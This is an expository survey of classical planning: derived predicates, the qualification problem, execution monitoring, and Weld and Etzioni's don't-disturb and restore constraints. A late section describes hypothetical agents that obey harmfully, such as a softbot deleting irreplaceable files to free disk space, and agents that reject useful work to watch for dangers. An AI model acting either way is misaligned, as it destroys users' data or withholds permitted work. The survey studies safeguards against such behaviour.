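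Many planning papers arrange the rules for derived predicates in layers and let a rule negate predicates derived in lower layers. For example, a rule that a room is empty if nothing is in it belongs one layer above the rule for "in". PDDL 2.2 is stricter and permits "not" only with basic predicates, which excludes this rule. Grundke and Röger proved that both versions can express exactly the same properties, and they describe a translation that removes the extra negations.

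### No reversal and no persistence

Derived predicates avoid a difficulty that arises in theories of indirect effects. If an author writes the rule that a suitcase is open when both latches are up, some of those theories allow the conclusion that lifting one latch makes the other snap shut, which keeps the suitcase closed. With a derived predicate, the planner applies the rule in one direction only, so it never concludes from a closed suitcase that a latch must go down.

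The second is Thielscher's pair of meshed gears, which start turning when someone switches on a lamp. An author can write that each gear turns if a motor drives it or if the other gear turns. The planner starts by treating both gears as still, so they can't set each other in motion without a motor.

However, derived facts don't persist once their conditions stop holding. If someone lifts both latches and then pushes one down again, a real suitcase stays open, but the rule that derives "open" from the latches makes it closed. A conditional effect of lifting a latch gives the right answer, because "open" is then a basic fluent and keeps its value. Derived predicates therefore suit facts that last only as long as their cause, such as which room a stacked object is in.

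The parcel world has a problem of this kind. While the vase is on the parcel, the planner derives the vase's room from the parcel's. When the robot sets the vase aside, the action must also add (placed-in vase store). Otherwise the vase is neither on another object nor recorded as placed in a room, so the planner can't derive a room for it.

Thiébaux and colleagues concede that their strict division into basic and derived predicates is "a bit restrictive" compared with theories such as Lin's, in which an action can set a fluent that also follows from a law. They defend the division as practical because the planner needs only simple reasoning to find the next state.

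### Translating the devices away

A planner that can't handle conditional effects or axioms might still solve a task that uses them if a program first translates them into something simpler. Nebel asked how concise such a translation can be. In his framework, the translation may take any amount of computing time, but the new domain must be at most polynomially larger than the old one. The program must also translate the actions without looking at the initial state or the goal, because otherwise it could solve the task itself and output a trivial one with the same answer.

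Nebel proved that, under these conditions, no translation can remove conditional effects if plans may grow only linearly (by at most a constant factor plus a constant number of steps). A translation does exist if plans may grow polynomially.

Instead of writing 1,024 versions of the carrying action, an author could write one, followed by a forced series of ten small steps. In each step, the planner either moves one of the ten objects or confirms that it isn't on the parcel. Each carry then takes 11 steps instead of one, and this factor grows with the number of objects.

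Axioms are harder to remove. Thiébaux and colleagues proved that, unless the complexity classes EXPTIME and PSPACE are equal, no translation can keep both the domain and the plans polynomial in size. EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and most researchers think it is larger than PSPACE. The result holds even if the rules contain no negation, and even if the translated actions may have quantifiers and conditional effects. The proof compares two questions:

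- With axioms, deciding whether a one-step plan exists is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME, because the rules can carry out an exponentially long computation within a single state.
- Without axioms, deciding whether a plan of polynomial length exists is in PSPACE, because a program can guess the plan and check it in polynomial memory.

A translation that kept both sizes polynomial would turn the first question into the second, and computers could then solve every EXPTIME problem in polynomial memory.

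The theorem depends on recursion, because if no rule refers to itself, directly or through other rules, a translation can replace the derived predicates in polynomial time without making plans longer. The exponential growth also requires predicates with many arguments, since a predicate with *k* arguments allows *m*ᵏ facts about *m* objects. The predicate "in" has only two arguments, so the worst case doesn't arise in the parcel world.

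Even there, a translation lengthens the plans. Thiébaux and colleagues constructed one that works for all stratified rules. It adds an action that applies the rules once and another that checks whether that produced any new facts, and the planner has to repeat them before it can rely on a derived fact. With ten objects stacked on the parcel, the three-step delivery grows to 17 steps. Eleven of them derive which rooms the parcel and the ten objects are in, and three confirm that nothing is missing.

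A simpler translation by Gazen and Knoblock turns each rule into an action that the planner can apply or skip. This can make an unsolvable task look solvable. Suppose the vase is stuck to the parcel, and the goal is to have the parcel in the office but not the vase. The planner delivers the parcel, applies the rule to the parcel but not to the vase, and reports success.

### Planning with and without axioms

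Thiébaux and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice. They extended the planner FF to handle axioms directly, called the result FFX, and compared it with the original FF running on translated versions of the same tasks.

One set of tasks came from power distribution. After a fault, the planner has to open and close switches so that the healthy lines get power again. Whether a line has power depends on a path of closed switches back to a source, which is a recursive property like the room of an object in a stack. For six known networks, the results were:

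| Network | Time with axioms (s) | Time, translated (s) | Steps with axioms | Steps, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 0.02 | 0.08 | 5 | 36 |
| small-rural | 0.06 | 0.41 | 6 | 44 |
| simple | 0.07 | 0.53 | 7 | 50 |
| random | 0.20 | 1.65 | 7 | 61 |
| simplified-rural | 0.68 | 7.81 | 6 | 44 |
| rural | 9.67 | 469.11 | 6 | 76 |

On the largest network, FFX was almost 50 times as fast as FF. In the blocks world, where a planner restacks blocks on a table, FFX was clearly faster in five of six settings and showed no clear gain in the sixth, which combined four actions with goals taken from a complete arrangement of blocks. A third domain, on errors in communication protocols, had no recursive rules. Translation lengthened its plans by only a small linear amount, but FF took much longer than FFX.

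The researchers think the difference arises because the translated tasks have more possible actions in each state, longer plans and a less informative estimate of the distance to the goal. The experiments cover only one planner and one general translation, but results from the 2004 competition also suggest that the translated tasks are harder. Several planners solved every power distribution task with explicit axioms. Only two teams also ran their planners on the translated tasks, and neither planner solved tasks larger than about half the largest size. Teams could choose which versions to enter, so the competition doesn't show how the other planners would have done on the translated tasks.

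Coles and Smith (2007) report in *Marvin* that the organisers could offer translated versions of only some problems, because the translated files became too large and the tasks too hard to solve. Coles and Smith therefore added direct support for derived predicates to their planner.

### Support in current planners

Hoffmann and Edelkamp (2005), in *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4*, argued that axioms add little work to the part of a planner that computes the next state, since the derived facts follow easily from the basic ones. Support has nevertheless remained uneven. Ivankovic and Haslum (2015), in *Optimal Planning with Axioms*, listed five recent planners that handled derived predicates, none of which guaranteed optimal plans. Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, observe that many planners still don't support axioms because of their complexity and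 the extra programming they require.

Competition rules have favoured conditional effects over derived predicates. The 2008 International Planning Competition (IPC) made derived predicates optional and offered equivalent versions without them. The 2014 IPC made conditional effects a core feature of its track for optimal plans, while derived predicates remained optional. The numeric tracks of the 2026 IPC use a subset of PDDL 2.1, which has no derived predicates.

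Fast Downward, a widely used planner, accepts both conditional effects and derived predicates, but not all its methods for estimating distance to the goal do. Axioms, the rules that define derived predicates, are awkward for estimates that ignore delete lists, because a derived fact can become false without being on any such list when a fact it depends on no longer holds.

*Delete Relaxation with Axioms* (Rivera Petit, Dold and colleagues, 2026) shows that two established ways of handling this can give wrong results. In its example, generators supply nodes A and D of a network, A and B pass power to each other, and C gets power from B or D. The goal is to cut the power at C, which can be done by switching off both generators. An estimate published with Fast Downward in 2006 accepts "no power at A" only after "no power at B", and vice versa, so it can accept neither and wrongly rates the goal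 as unreachable. The paper shows that FFX can make the same kind of error.

Their new estimates avoid the error. On 900 tasks in which any plan would do, a search using the best estimate solved 720. FFX solved 400, although some of its failures came from trouble reading one domain's files. The gain was much smaller when plans had to be optimal. A search using the best estimate solved 507 of 1,217 tasks, and one with practically no estimate solved 501.

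Robots also need support for derived predicates during execution. *Plan your Self-Adaptation!* (2026) describes a system that adapts a robot's software and its tasks together. The developers used Fast Downward for planning because it supports derived predicates, but they had to add these to PlanSys2, which executes the plans, and change how PlanSys2 checks preconditions and applies effects.

Little and Muise studied how a robot can tell whether its plan will still succeed after an unexpected change. Their program regresses the goal through the plan and looks for a small set of basic facts that guarantees the derived ones. This reduced the number of variables to watch by up to 70 per cent.

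### Causal paths that the author must foresee

The rule for "in" also covers objects its author never thought of, as long as someone records in the problem file what they stand on. If the fact (on vase parcel) is missing from the file, the closed-world assumption makes it false, and the rule can't move the vase.

The rule also covers only one kind of connection. If a ribbon ties the vase to the parcel, the vase will follow the parcel out of the store, but the planner won't predict this. Once the author thinks of ribbons, the repair is easy. One more alternative in the rule is enough, and no action has to change:

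```
(exists (?y) (and (tied-to ?x ?y) (in ?y ?r)))
```

With conditional effects, the author would have to edit every action that moves something. Derived predicates make a causal path easier to describe once the author has foreseen it, but a planner can't detect a path the author left out. For example, opening a door may knock over a vase behind it, but if the author omitted that effect, the only change in the planner's state is that the door is open.

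## The qualification problem, or conditions that cannot all be listed

An author can overlook an obstacle to an action as easily as one of its effects. In the parcel world, the robot can open the door whenever it is closed. A real door may also be locked, jammed or blocked by a cupboard. The author can add a precondition for each of these, but someone will always think of another obstacle.

### Leaks, oars and potatoes

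In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) tried to write down the common knowledge that a boat can take people across water. In the simplest version, if things enter a boat, someone propels it to another point on the shore, and the things get out, then they are at that point. McCarthy considered this too rigid to be true, because a rowboat may have a leak or no oars. The statement can be amended to cover these cases, but a critic can still demand another qualification, such as that no passing hawk drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. In 1980 McCarthy added that the oars and rowlocks must be unbroken and fit each other. He also imagined an "inventive dunce" who rejects every solution to a river-crossing puzzle, finally objecting that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

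The other standard example is a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, credit it to McCarthy and distinguish three difficulties. The language of the domain may have no term for an obstacle. Even if it does, listing every obstacle may be impossible. A program with a complete list may not have time to check it before every action. Ginsberg and Smith address the second and third difficulties but not the first.

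In *The Qualification Problem* (2001), Thielscher points out that even if the driver checks the tailpipe, it could become blocked during the walk round to the front door. He concludes that "there is no potato in the tailpipe" should not be an ordinary precondition, because a reasoner would then have to verify it before predicting that the car will start.

The effect of an extra precondition depends on the formalism. Suppose the author adds a fluent door-jammed and gives open-door the precondition "not door-jammed". In a logical theory, goal regression then adds "door not jammed" to the conditions on S₀, and the theory doesn't prove that the plan works until someone supplies that fact. In STRIPS, the closed-world assumption makes door-jammed false if the problem file omits it, so the planner treats the precondition as satisfied. STRIPS therefore has a crude default, but only for obstacles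 that the author has listed.

### Impossible actions and failed ones

Thielscher, following Michael Gelfond and colleagues, calls a condition that makes an action impossible a *strong qualification*. For example, the robot cannot open a locked door. A *weak qualification* leaves the action possible but prevents its usual effects or adds unexpected ones. For example, the robot may set off with a parcel that has a torn handle, and the parcel may then fall. In Thielscher's own example, a robot picks up a slippery block, which slips out of the gripper on the way and lands on the table.

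An author writes a strong qualification into the preconditions and a weak one into the effects. For the torn handle, the effects of carry-parcel-to-office become:

```
  :effect (and (robot-in-office)
               (when (not (handle-torn)) (parcel-in-office))
               (when (handle-torn) (not (holding-parcel))))
```

If the handle is torn, the robot arrives at the office empty-handed and the parcel stays in the store. If an intact handle were a precondition instead, the planner would also avoid the action when the handle is torn, but it couldn't predict where the parcel would end up if the robot tried anyway.

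Ginsberg and Smith describe the same gap for a robot that tries to push a block into an occupied place. A law that two blocks can't share a place shows that the move is blocked, but not whether the first block stops, pushes the second away or damages it. To predict that, the author needs to describe the situation in more detail, for example with forces and accelerations.

### Possible unless something prevents it

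McCarthy's remedy was to write that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The "somethings", such as a lack of oars, become objects in the theory. Circumscription, which he later also applied to persistence, then yields the conjecture that no such object exists beyond those that follow from the known facts. A precondition axiom for the parcel world, in Thielscher's notation, could be:

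Poss(open-door, *s*) ↔ ¬door-open(*s*) ∧ ¬Ab(door, *s*) ∧ ¬Ab(gripper, *s*)

Here Ab(door, *s*) means that something is wrong with the door in situation *s*. The author writes each known obstacle on a separate line, such as "if the door is locked, then Ab(door, *s*)", and never has to edit the axiom for the action. A program with no information about a lock concludes that the robot can open the door, and withdraws that conclusion if it learns that the door is locked.

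The axiom also allows for unnamed obstacles, because Ab(door, *s*) can be true without a stated reason. If a robot pushes a closed door and it doesn't open, the robot can record the failure consistently. Under the original precondition, "possible if and only if the door is closed", the same observation would contradict the theory.

Taken literally, the new rule seems empty because it amounts to "the boat can be used unless it can't". McCarthy agreed but said the rule is useful because it suggests making a plan with the boat. Others had proposed using probabilities instead. He answered that people think of the normal case before they consider bridges and sea monsters, let alone how likely these are. This supports starting with the normal case, but it doesn't justify a robot ignoring a reliable estimate of how often a door jams.

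McCarthy was cautious about what the default establishes. Someone solving a puzzle may assume the boat is sound, but someone at a real river should treat this as a hypothesis. A program could carry out its plan at once or first look for facts that might change it.

### Preconditions hidden in laws

Ginsberg and Smith found that even familiar obstacles are hard to list, because they depend on indirect effects. A robot normally can't move a block to an occupied place. But if the block in the way is joined to the one the robot is moving, like the two ends of a dumbbell, it moves too and frees the place. If a third block stands where the joined block has to go, the move is again impossible. Each complication makes the rule longer. Each of *n* separate blocks also has *n* − 1 places that other blocks occupy, so for 100 blocks there are 9,900 obstacles to record.

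Their alternative is to compute the result of an action first and then check it against general laws. If the result breaks a law that can block the action, the action was impossible. They use two laws about blocks:

- No object is in two places at once.
- No two objects are in the same place.

Both laws have the form "not both", but they must be applied differently to a move. Under the law about one object, moving a block has the indirect effect that it is no longer in its old place. The law about two objects makes the move impossible if the destination is occupied. The formulas don't determine whether a law blocks an action or adds an indirect effect, since a powerful arm might knock the other block aside. Similarly, a potato may stop a car, but surely not a space shuttle. Ginsberg and Smith therefore ask the author to specify which laws can block each action.

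In *State Constraints Revisited*, Lin and Reiter (1994) distinguished *ramification constraints*, which produce indirect effects, from *qualification constraints*, which forbid actions. Constraints of either kind can have the same form, so the person writing the specification has to state which is meant. *Reasoning About Actions* proposes a language for stating this, in which two constraints with the same first-order form can behave differently.

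McIlraith's model of the power plant includes a qualification constraint that the pump and the manual filling are never on together. Regressing this constraint through the action of switching on the pump gives the precondition that the manual filling is off. If she had classified it as a ramification constraint, switching on the pump would instead turn the manual filling off. A planner would then produce a shorter plan, which might not work in the real plant.

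Thielscher objects that deriving preconditions from laws is a different problem from McCarthy's. A correct plan must provably satisfy the derived preconditions, whereas McCarthy meant conditions that a reasoner may assume without proof. From a law about blocked exhausts, a program can work out that a potato in the tailpipe prevents the engine from starting, but not whether there is a potato in the tailpipe.

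### When a caused obstacle is explained away

Vladimir Lifschitz discovered in 1987 that assuming by default that nothing is abnormal causes problems when one action creates an obstacle for the next. In Thielscher's example, a robot has some glue, and blocks A and B are clear. The robot considers gluing A to the table and then moving A onto B. Gluing requires that the block, the gripper and the glue are all normal. A glued block counts as abnormal, because nobody can move it.

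Nothing suggests a fault at the start, so the gluing should succeed and the move should then fail. This outcome contains one abnormality, the stuck block. But if the glue was bad from the beginning, the gluing is impossible, the block never gets stuck, and there is again only one abnormality. Minimising abnormality leaves four kinds of model:

| The only abnormality | Can the robot glue A at the start? | Can it move A at the start? |
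|---|---|---|
| A is stuck after the gluing | yes | yes |
| A is stuck at the start | no | no |
| the gripper is broken at the start | no | no |
| the glue is unusable at the start | no | yes |

Only the model in the top row is intended, and Thielscher calls the others *anomalous models*. Because the four kinds of model differ on whether each action is possible at the start, the robot can't conclude that either one is. It can no longer make any plan with these two actions, even though nothing is wrong.

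Thielscher traces the failure to the same source as the Yale shooting problem. The robot's own action explains why A is stuck, but a broken gripper would have no cause, like the unloading of the gun in the Yale problem. He therefore treats abnormalities as fluents that actions can change, and assumes by default only that nothing is abnormal at the start and that no abnormality arises later without a cause. Gluing makes A immovable through a causal relationship, just as carrying the parcel moves the vase. All the default assumptions can then be true together, and only the intended outcome remains.

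The abnormality also persists like any other fluent, so a robot that glues A down and then moves other blocks will still treat A as stuck.

Shoham's rule of letting abnormalities happen as late as possible would also select the intended model here, but Thielscher notes that the rule works only if actions have definite outcomes and the reasoner knows the complete state. His own method can handle glue that may dry out when the robot exposes it to air. The drying would have a cause, so the default doesn't rule it out, and a careful robot won't count on using the glue afterwards.

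The repair depends on solutions to the frame and ramification problems, because obstacles now arise and persist in the same way as other facts. It also depends on the author, because if nobody writes down that glue makes a block immovable, the robot will again expect to move a glued block.

The theory also helps explain unexpected failures. If the robot can't move a block, the theory implies that either the block or the gripper is at fault. If the theory also states that toy blocks are almost always movable, the robot infers that the gripper is the more likely cause. Thielscher also allows for *accidents*, failures that don't normally recur. With suitable priorities, a robot that drops a block once treats this as an accident and tries again. If it drops the block a second time, it concludes that the block can't be transported.

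Thielscher reports that a system built on this theory has successfully controlled robots. He leaves open how a program could avoid considering all the possible obstacles until there is some sign of one, which is the same difficulty of checking.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

Classical planners treat the listed preconditions as complete instead of reasoning about abnormality, and a separate program checks the world while the robot carries out the plan. An essay on the website Meaningness defends the everyday version of this approach, arguing that someone who gets to the river can look at the boat and see problems that nobody could have anticipated.

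Fikes, Hart and Nilsson described an early program of this kind, PLANEX, in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972). It carried out STRIPS plans with the help of a *triangle table*, which records which facts each action needs and which earlier action supplies them. Leaving out facts that no later step needs, the table for the parcel plan is:

| Needed for | True from the start | Added by open-door | Added by lift-parcel | Added by carry-parcel-to-office |
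|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-door | door closed | | | |
| lift-parcel | hands empty, robot and parcel in store | | | |
| carry-parcel-to-office | robot in store | door open | parcel held | |
| the goal | | | | parcel in office |

The plan can work from a given action onwards if a set of facts called the *kernel* is true. The kernel consists of the entries in that action's row and all rows below it that lie to the left of the action's own column. Before carry-parcel-to-office, the kernel is "robot in store, door open, parcel held". Before open-door, it is the same four conditions that goal regression gave for the whole plan.

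PLANEX looks for the latest kernel whose facts are all true and performs the action that follows it. This lets it skip or repeat steps:

- If someone left the door open before the start, the kernel before lift-parcel is already true, and the robot skips open-door.
- If the parcel slips out of the gripper in the store, the same kernel is true again, and the robot repeats lift-parcel.
- If a colleague shuts the door while the robot is holding the parcel, no kernel is true, and the robot needs a new plan.

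*Replanning* means running the planner again with the current state as the initial state. For the colleague, the new plan is to open the door and carry the parcel through.

### The jammed door

Now suppose the door is jammed. The robot performs open-door and the door stays closed. The monitoring program detects this, but the kernel before open-door is still true, so the robot tries again, and could go on trying forever. Replanning doesn't help either, because the state and the domain file are the same as before, and nothing in them would lead the planner to return a different plan.

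To get any further, the robot has to record what it has learnt. The author could add a fluent door-jammed, make "not door-jammed" a precondition of open-door, and have the monitoring program set door-jammed to true after two failed attempts. The planner could then find another route if the domain had a second door, but the parcel world has only one, so the planner reports that no plan exists.

By then it may be too late. Suppose the domain doesn't allow the robot to carry the parcel with the vase on it. The shortest plan then has four steps, and set-vase-aside can come before or after open-door. No action in the domain puts the vase back on the parcel, so a robot that moves the vase and then finds the door jammed can neither deliver the parcel nor restore the original arrangement. Trying the door first would have revealed the jam before anything was moved, but a planner that counts steps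 ranks both orders equally. The essay on Meaningness concedes that dealing with problems as they arise can mean "painting yourself into a corner", and recommends more careful reasoning where such mistakes are costly or likely.

### Planning with suspected gaps

A domain author often suspects that a description is incomplete without knowing what is missing. *Robust Planning with Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) lets the domain author annotate actions with possible preconditions and effects. Each annotation may be real or not, so *K* annotations give 2ᴷ complete versions of the domain. A plan's *robustness* is the total probability of the versions in which it reaches the goal.

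In the original parcel world, for example, the author might suspect that opening the door requires empty hands, and that carrying the parcel requires the vase to be off it. If each suspicion has an independent probability of one half, the four versions are equally likely:

| Plan | Versions in which it works | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| lift-parcel, open-door, carry-parcel-to-office | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
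| open-door, lift-parcel, carry-parcel-to-office | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| open-door, set-vase-aside, lift-parcel, carry-parcel-to-office | 4 of 4 | 1 |

An ordinary planner would treat the two three-step plans as equally good and prefer either to the longer one.

Nguyen and his co-authors proved that computing a plan's robustness is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. With 20 annotations, there are more than a million versions of the model. Their planner, PISA, therefore uses a heuristic search guided by robustness. In most of the domains they tested, it found better plans in less time than an earlier planner for incomplete models.

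The score covers only gaps the author suspected. A plan with robustness 1 still fails if the door jams and no annotation covers jamming. The score also depends only on whether the plan reaches the goal. Moving set-vase-aside to the front of the four-step plan leaves its robustness at 1, although the robot then disturbs the vase before trying the door.

PLANEX is limited in the same way, because its kernels contain only facts that the rest of the plan needs. If the vase falls off and breaks while the robot is lifting the parcel, the kernel before carry-parcel-to-office is still true, because the robot is in the store, the door is open and the parcel is in the robot's grip. The robot therefore continues with the delivery.

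## Goals that say what must not be disturbed

A robot that delivers the parcel after breaking the vase has still reached its goal, because the goal mentions only the parcel. When Klassen and colleagues define STRIPS goals, they point out that a fluent the user leaves out can take any value. This differs from an action description, where a fluent the author leaves out keeps its value.

In the version of the parcel world where carrying the parcel moves a vase standing on it, the three-step plan puts the parcel in the office as requested but also makes four other changes. The door is open, the robot is in the office, the vase is in the office, and the robot is still holding the parcel.

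The user can't solve this by requiring every other fluent to end as it began. At the start, the vase is on the parcel and in the store. Once the parcel is in the office, the vase has either travelled with it or come off it, so at least one more fluent must change, and someone has to decide which changes matter.

### Potholes and full disks

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed a way to tell a planner about such decisions. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In Asimov's stories this rule takes priority over obeying orders. Weld and Etzioni give two examples of obedience that causes damage:

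- A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, but doesn't clear its steamroller, the leftover tar and the spilled oil off the busy road.
- A *softbot*, or software robot, has to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up to tape.

One option was to give the planner a utility function, which ranks all possible outcomes. But the planner would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. A second option was to make the agent prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless, but this also required too much computation. A third was to engineer a simple reactive agent to behave safely, but engineers would have to repeat the work for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

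Weld and Etzioni instead added two kinds of constraint to classical planning. They kept its usual assumptions of complete information, predictable actions and no outside events. They also banned general laws such as "a vase is in the same room as the parcel it stands on", and required each action description to list every change. This leaves the ramification problem to whoever writes the descriptions. In the original parcel world, where carry-parcel-to-office doesn't list the vase, a constraint on the vase's location would have no effect. The planner would approve the three-step plan, and the vase would go to the office anyway.

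### What a don't-disturb constraint forbids

A *don't-disturb constraint* is a requirement that no action in the plan make a stated condition false where it was true at the start. For the softbot, a user could write:

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(*f*) ∨ is-file(*f*))

The variable *f* stands for any file. The constraint lets the softbot delete a file that is on tape, but not the only copy.

Let *W*₀ be the initial state and *W*ⱼ the state after the *j*-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if the following is true for every *j* and every way θ of replacing the variables in C with objects:

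if Cθ is true in *W*₀, then Cθ is true in *W*ⱼ

The "if" means that the agent is responsible only for new violations. Suppose the constraint is that all of a certain user's files be protected from reading, and one of them is already readable. The agent doesn't have to protect that file, but it must not make any others readable.

Don't-disturb constraints can't contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. If users could instead demand that conditions be true, someone would have to check that the demands are compatible, and Weld and Etzioni note that no algorithm can do this in general.

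They even allow dont-disturb(P(*x*) ∧ ¬P(*x*)), which they interpret as forbidding any change to P. This works only if P(*x*) and ¬P(*x*) are treated as separate constraints, because the whole conjunction is never true at the start and so would forbid nothing under the definition.

Don't-disturb constraints take priority over the user's goal. If the softbot can free disk space only by deleting unsaved files, it should refuse the request.

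### Checking each action before adding it

Weld and Etzioni's planner builds a plan by adding actions that achieve open subgoals. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and computes the condition under which the effect would violate the constraint. For example, an effect that makes P false violates dont-disturb(P ∨ Q) only if Q is false too. If a violation is possible, the planner has four options:

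- *Disavow*: if the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner adds the action without further changes.
- *Confront*: if the effect is conditional, the planner adds the action along with a subgoal that makes the effect's condition false when the agent acts.
- *Evade*: the planner adds a subgoal that keeps the constraint true in some other way after the action.
- *Refuse*: the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal.

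Suppose the softbot considers deleting paper.tex, which isn't on tape. The file exists at the start, so the planner can't disavow the deletion. It can't confront the deletion either, because the effect is unconditional. It can evade the violation by first copying the file to tape, or refuse to delete the file.

The rule for disavowing is too permissive when a constraint contains "or". Suppose the constraint is that paper.tex is on disk or on tape, and the softbot copies the file to tape, deletes it from the disk and later erases the tape. Erasing the tape makes "paper.tex is on tape" false, but that was also false at the start, so the rule lets the planner add the action. This destroys the only remaining copy and violates the formal definition. The planner should check whether the whole constraint was false at the start, not just whether the effect was already true.

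For an action with *e* effects and a constraint with *c* basic conditions, the test takes only time proportional to *e* × *c*. Disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, the time for confronting depends on the size of the effect's condition, and refusing takes constant time. To evade a violation, the planner has to regress a condition through the action.

The number of plans the planner will have to consider is harder to estimate. Refusing actions leaves fewer options, which can speed up the search. But the remaining plans may be much longer, and Weld and Etzioni warn that the planner may never stop looking for a safe one.

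### Cleaning up afterwards

Some changes are acceptable during a plan but not at the end. An agent may open a drawer as long as it closes it again. For these cases, Weld and Etzioni use a *restore constraint*, which requires that a condition true at the start be true again when the plan ends, unless the goal contradicts it. With G for the goal and *W*ₙ for the final state, the definition of restore(C) is:

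if Cθ is true in *W*₀, then Cθ is true in *W*ₙ or G implies ¬Cθ

For example, restore(compressed(*f*)) requires a softbot to recompress any files it had to unpack. A user could get the same result for a single file by adding "this file is compressed" to the goal, but the constraint covers all files and the user can keep it for later tasks.

The planner first finds a safe plan without considering tidiness. It then checks the plan for effects that violate restore constraints and adds a clean-up goal for each violation. It also checks the clean-up actions for new violations, because cleaning a countertop can drop crumbs on the floor. If it can't achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next. This is more lenient than the definition, which allows a mess only if the goal requires it.

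The planner may also miss a tidy plan. Suppose two actions could achieve the goal, and only one leaves a permanent mess. If the planner picks that one, it can't remove the mess later. It could go back and reconsider the choice, but then it might end up searching through every way of reaching the goal. Weld and Etzioni report that this didn't happen in the cases they looked at. They say this is because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, and because planners can probably achieve most clean-up goals in any order without undoing earlier ones.

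### The vase and the door

In the parcel world with the conditional effect, these constraints lead to the following plans:

| Constraints | What the planner does | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing further | open-door, lift-parcel, carry-parcel-to-office |
| dont-disturb(not vase-in-office) | confronts the vase's move | set-vase-aside, open-door, lift-parcel, carry-parcel-to-office |
| the same, and restore(not door-open) | also adds a clean-up goal | set-vase-aside, open-door, lift-parcel, carry-parcel-to-office, close-door |
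| dont-disturb(not door-open) | refuses to open the door | none |

If the vase must stay in the store, the planner detects a possible violation when it considers carry-parcel-to-office. The vase moves only if it is on the parcel, so the planner adds the subgoal "not vase-on-parcel", which set-vase-aside achieves. The robot has to set the vase aside before lifting the parcel because set-vase-aside requires empty hands.

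The new plan still makes four unrequested changes. The vase now stays in the store, but it is no longer on the parcel. If the user also protects vase-on-parcel, the planner cannot use set-vase-aside and has no plan for the delivery, even though the two constraints are consistent with each other.

If the goal requires the door to be closed again afterwards, the plan needs a close-door action at the end, since the robot needs the door open to carry the parcel through. If the door must never open, the delivery is impossible. The door starts closed, and open-door always opens it. The constraint has no alternative condition that could keep it true, so the planner must leave out open-door, and no other action opens the door.

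### Eggs, bystanders and other open questions

Weld and Etzioni called their paper a "call to arms" and listed several problems it left open. They didn't claim to have found the right way to represent harm.

Some goals legitimately use things up. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but the agent shouldn't break more than it needs. A user could tell the agent to use as little of a resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least might mean examining every plan, which the authors wanted to avoid.

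Asimov's rule also covers harm through inaction. Extending the constraints to other people's actions could make the agent clean up after Sam or stop him from deleting his files. But the agent doesn't know Sam's goals, so it might undo changes he wanted or tidy up while he is still working. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find this "extremely annoying". The agent might also reject useful work and spend all its time watching for dangers it could prevent.

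They also asked how to handle trade-offs without the burden of decision theory, and thought the most important step was to relax the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

### Leaving things alone without knowing their state

The softbot in the example was based on the Internet Softbot, a program built at the University of Washington that carried out requests with UNIX commands and internet services. Its planner guaranteed that a plan would achieve the goal, provided its assumptions were true. Its developers, Etzioni and Weld, argue in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994) that this guarantee isn't enough, because many plans can achieve the same goal with different side effects. They wanted the softbot to refuse destructive changes, tidy up, limit its use of resources and block human actions with unintended consequences. But they described their ideas about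 safety as preliminary and "as yet unimplemented", so the softbot provides no evidence of how well the constraints work.

Unlike a classical planner, the softbot couldn't treat a missing fact as false, so it needed goals to learn things as well as goals to change them. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner for the softbot whose action descriptions mark this difference. Before it lists the files in a directory, the softbot has to "satisfy" the condition that it is in that directory and "find out" the directory's path. Without this distinction, a robot asked whether the door is closed could close it and truthfully answer yes.

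In the planning language SADL, the annotation "hands-off" forbids the agent to change a given fluent (Golden 1998, *Leap Before You Look*). SADL builds on an earlier language from *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues 1992). An agent can follow a hands-off instruction without knowing the fluent's value. For example, if it doesn't know whether a file is protected, it can leave the file's protection unchanged.

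*Leap Before You Look* calls hands-off a *maintenance goal*. A maintenance goal requires a condition to hold throughout the plan, not only at its end.

### Conditions on the whole plan

PDDL3, the version of the standard planning language used in the 2006 competition, lets users put conditions on the whole sequence of states that a plan produces. In PDDL3, a user could keep the vase in the store with:

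```
(:constraints (always (not (vase-in-office))))
```

"Always" requires the condition in every state, including the initial one. "Sometime" requires it in at least one state. For example, (sometime (robot-in-office)) requires the robot to visit the office at some point, wherever it finishes.

"Always" and don't-disturb differ if the condition is false at the start. Suppose a colleague has left the door open. Under (always (not (door-open))), no plan is acceptable, not even the empty one, because the initial state already violates the constraint. Under dont-disturb(not door-open), the robot can deliver the parcel through the open door, since it didn't cause the violation. "Always" is better if an open door is dangerous in itself, for example because it would let a fire spread, while don't-disturb is better if the user only wants the robot not to open the door.

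### Planning with avoid conditions

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies how a planner can best use avoid conditions, a common special case in which the user gives a formula φ that must be false from the initial state to the end of the plan. The user could instead add "not φ" to the goal and to every action's preconditions, but a separate condition is easier to write and more natural.

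Researchers have tested three ways of translating the requirement that φ never be true into an ordinary planning task. One adds "not φ" to every action's preconditions and to the goal. Another encodes the constraint as a small automaton that checks each state between actions. The third defines a derived predicate that is true whenever φ is, and requires it to be false. The researchers compared these translations with a simple search that discards every state where φ is true.

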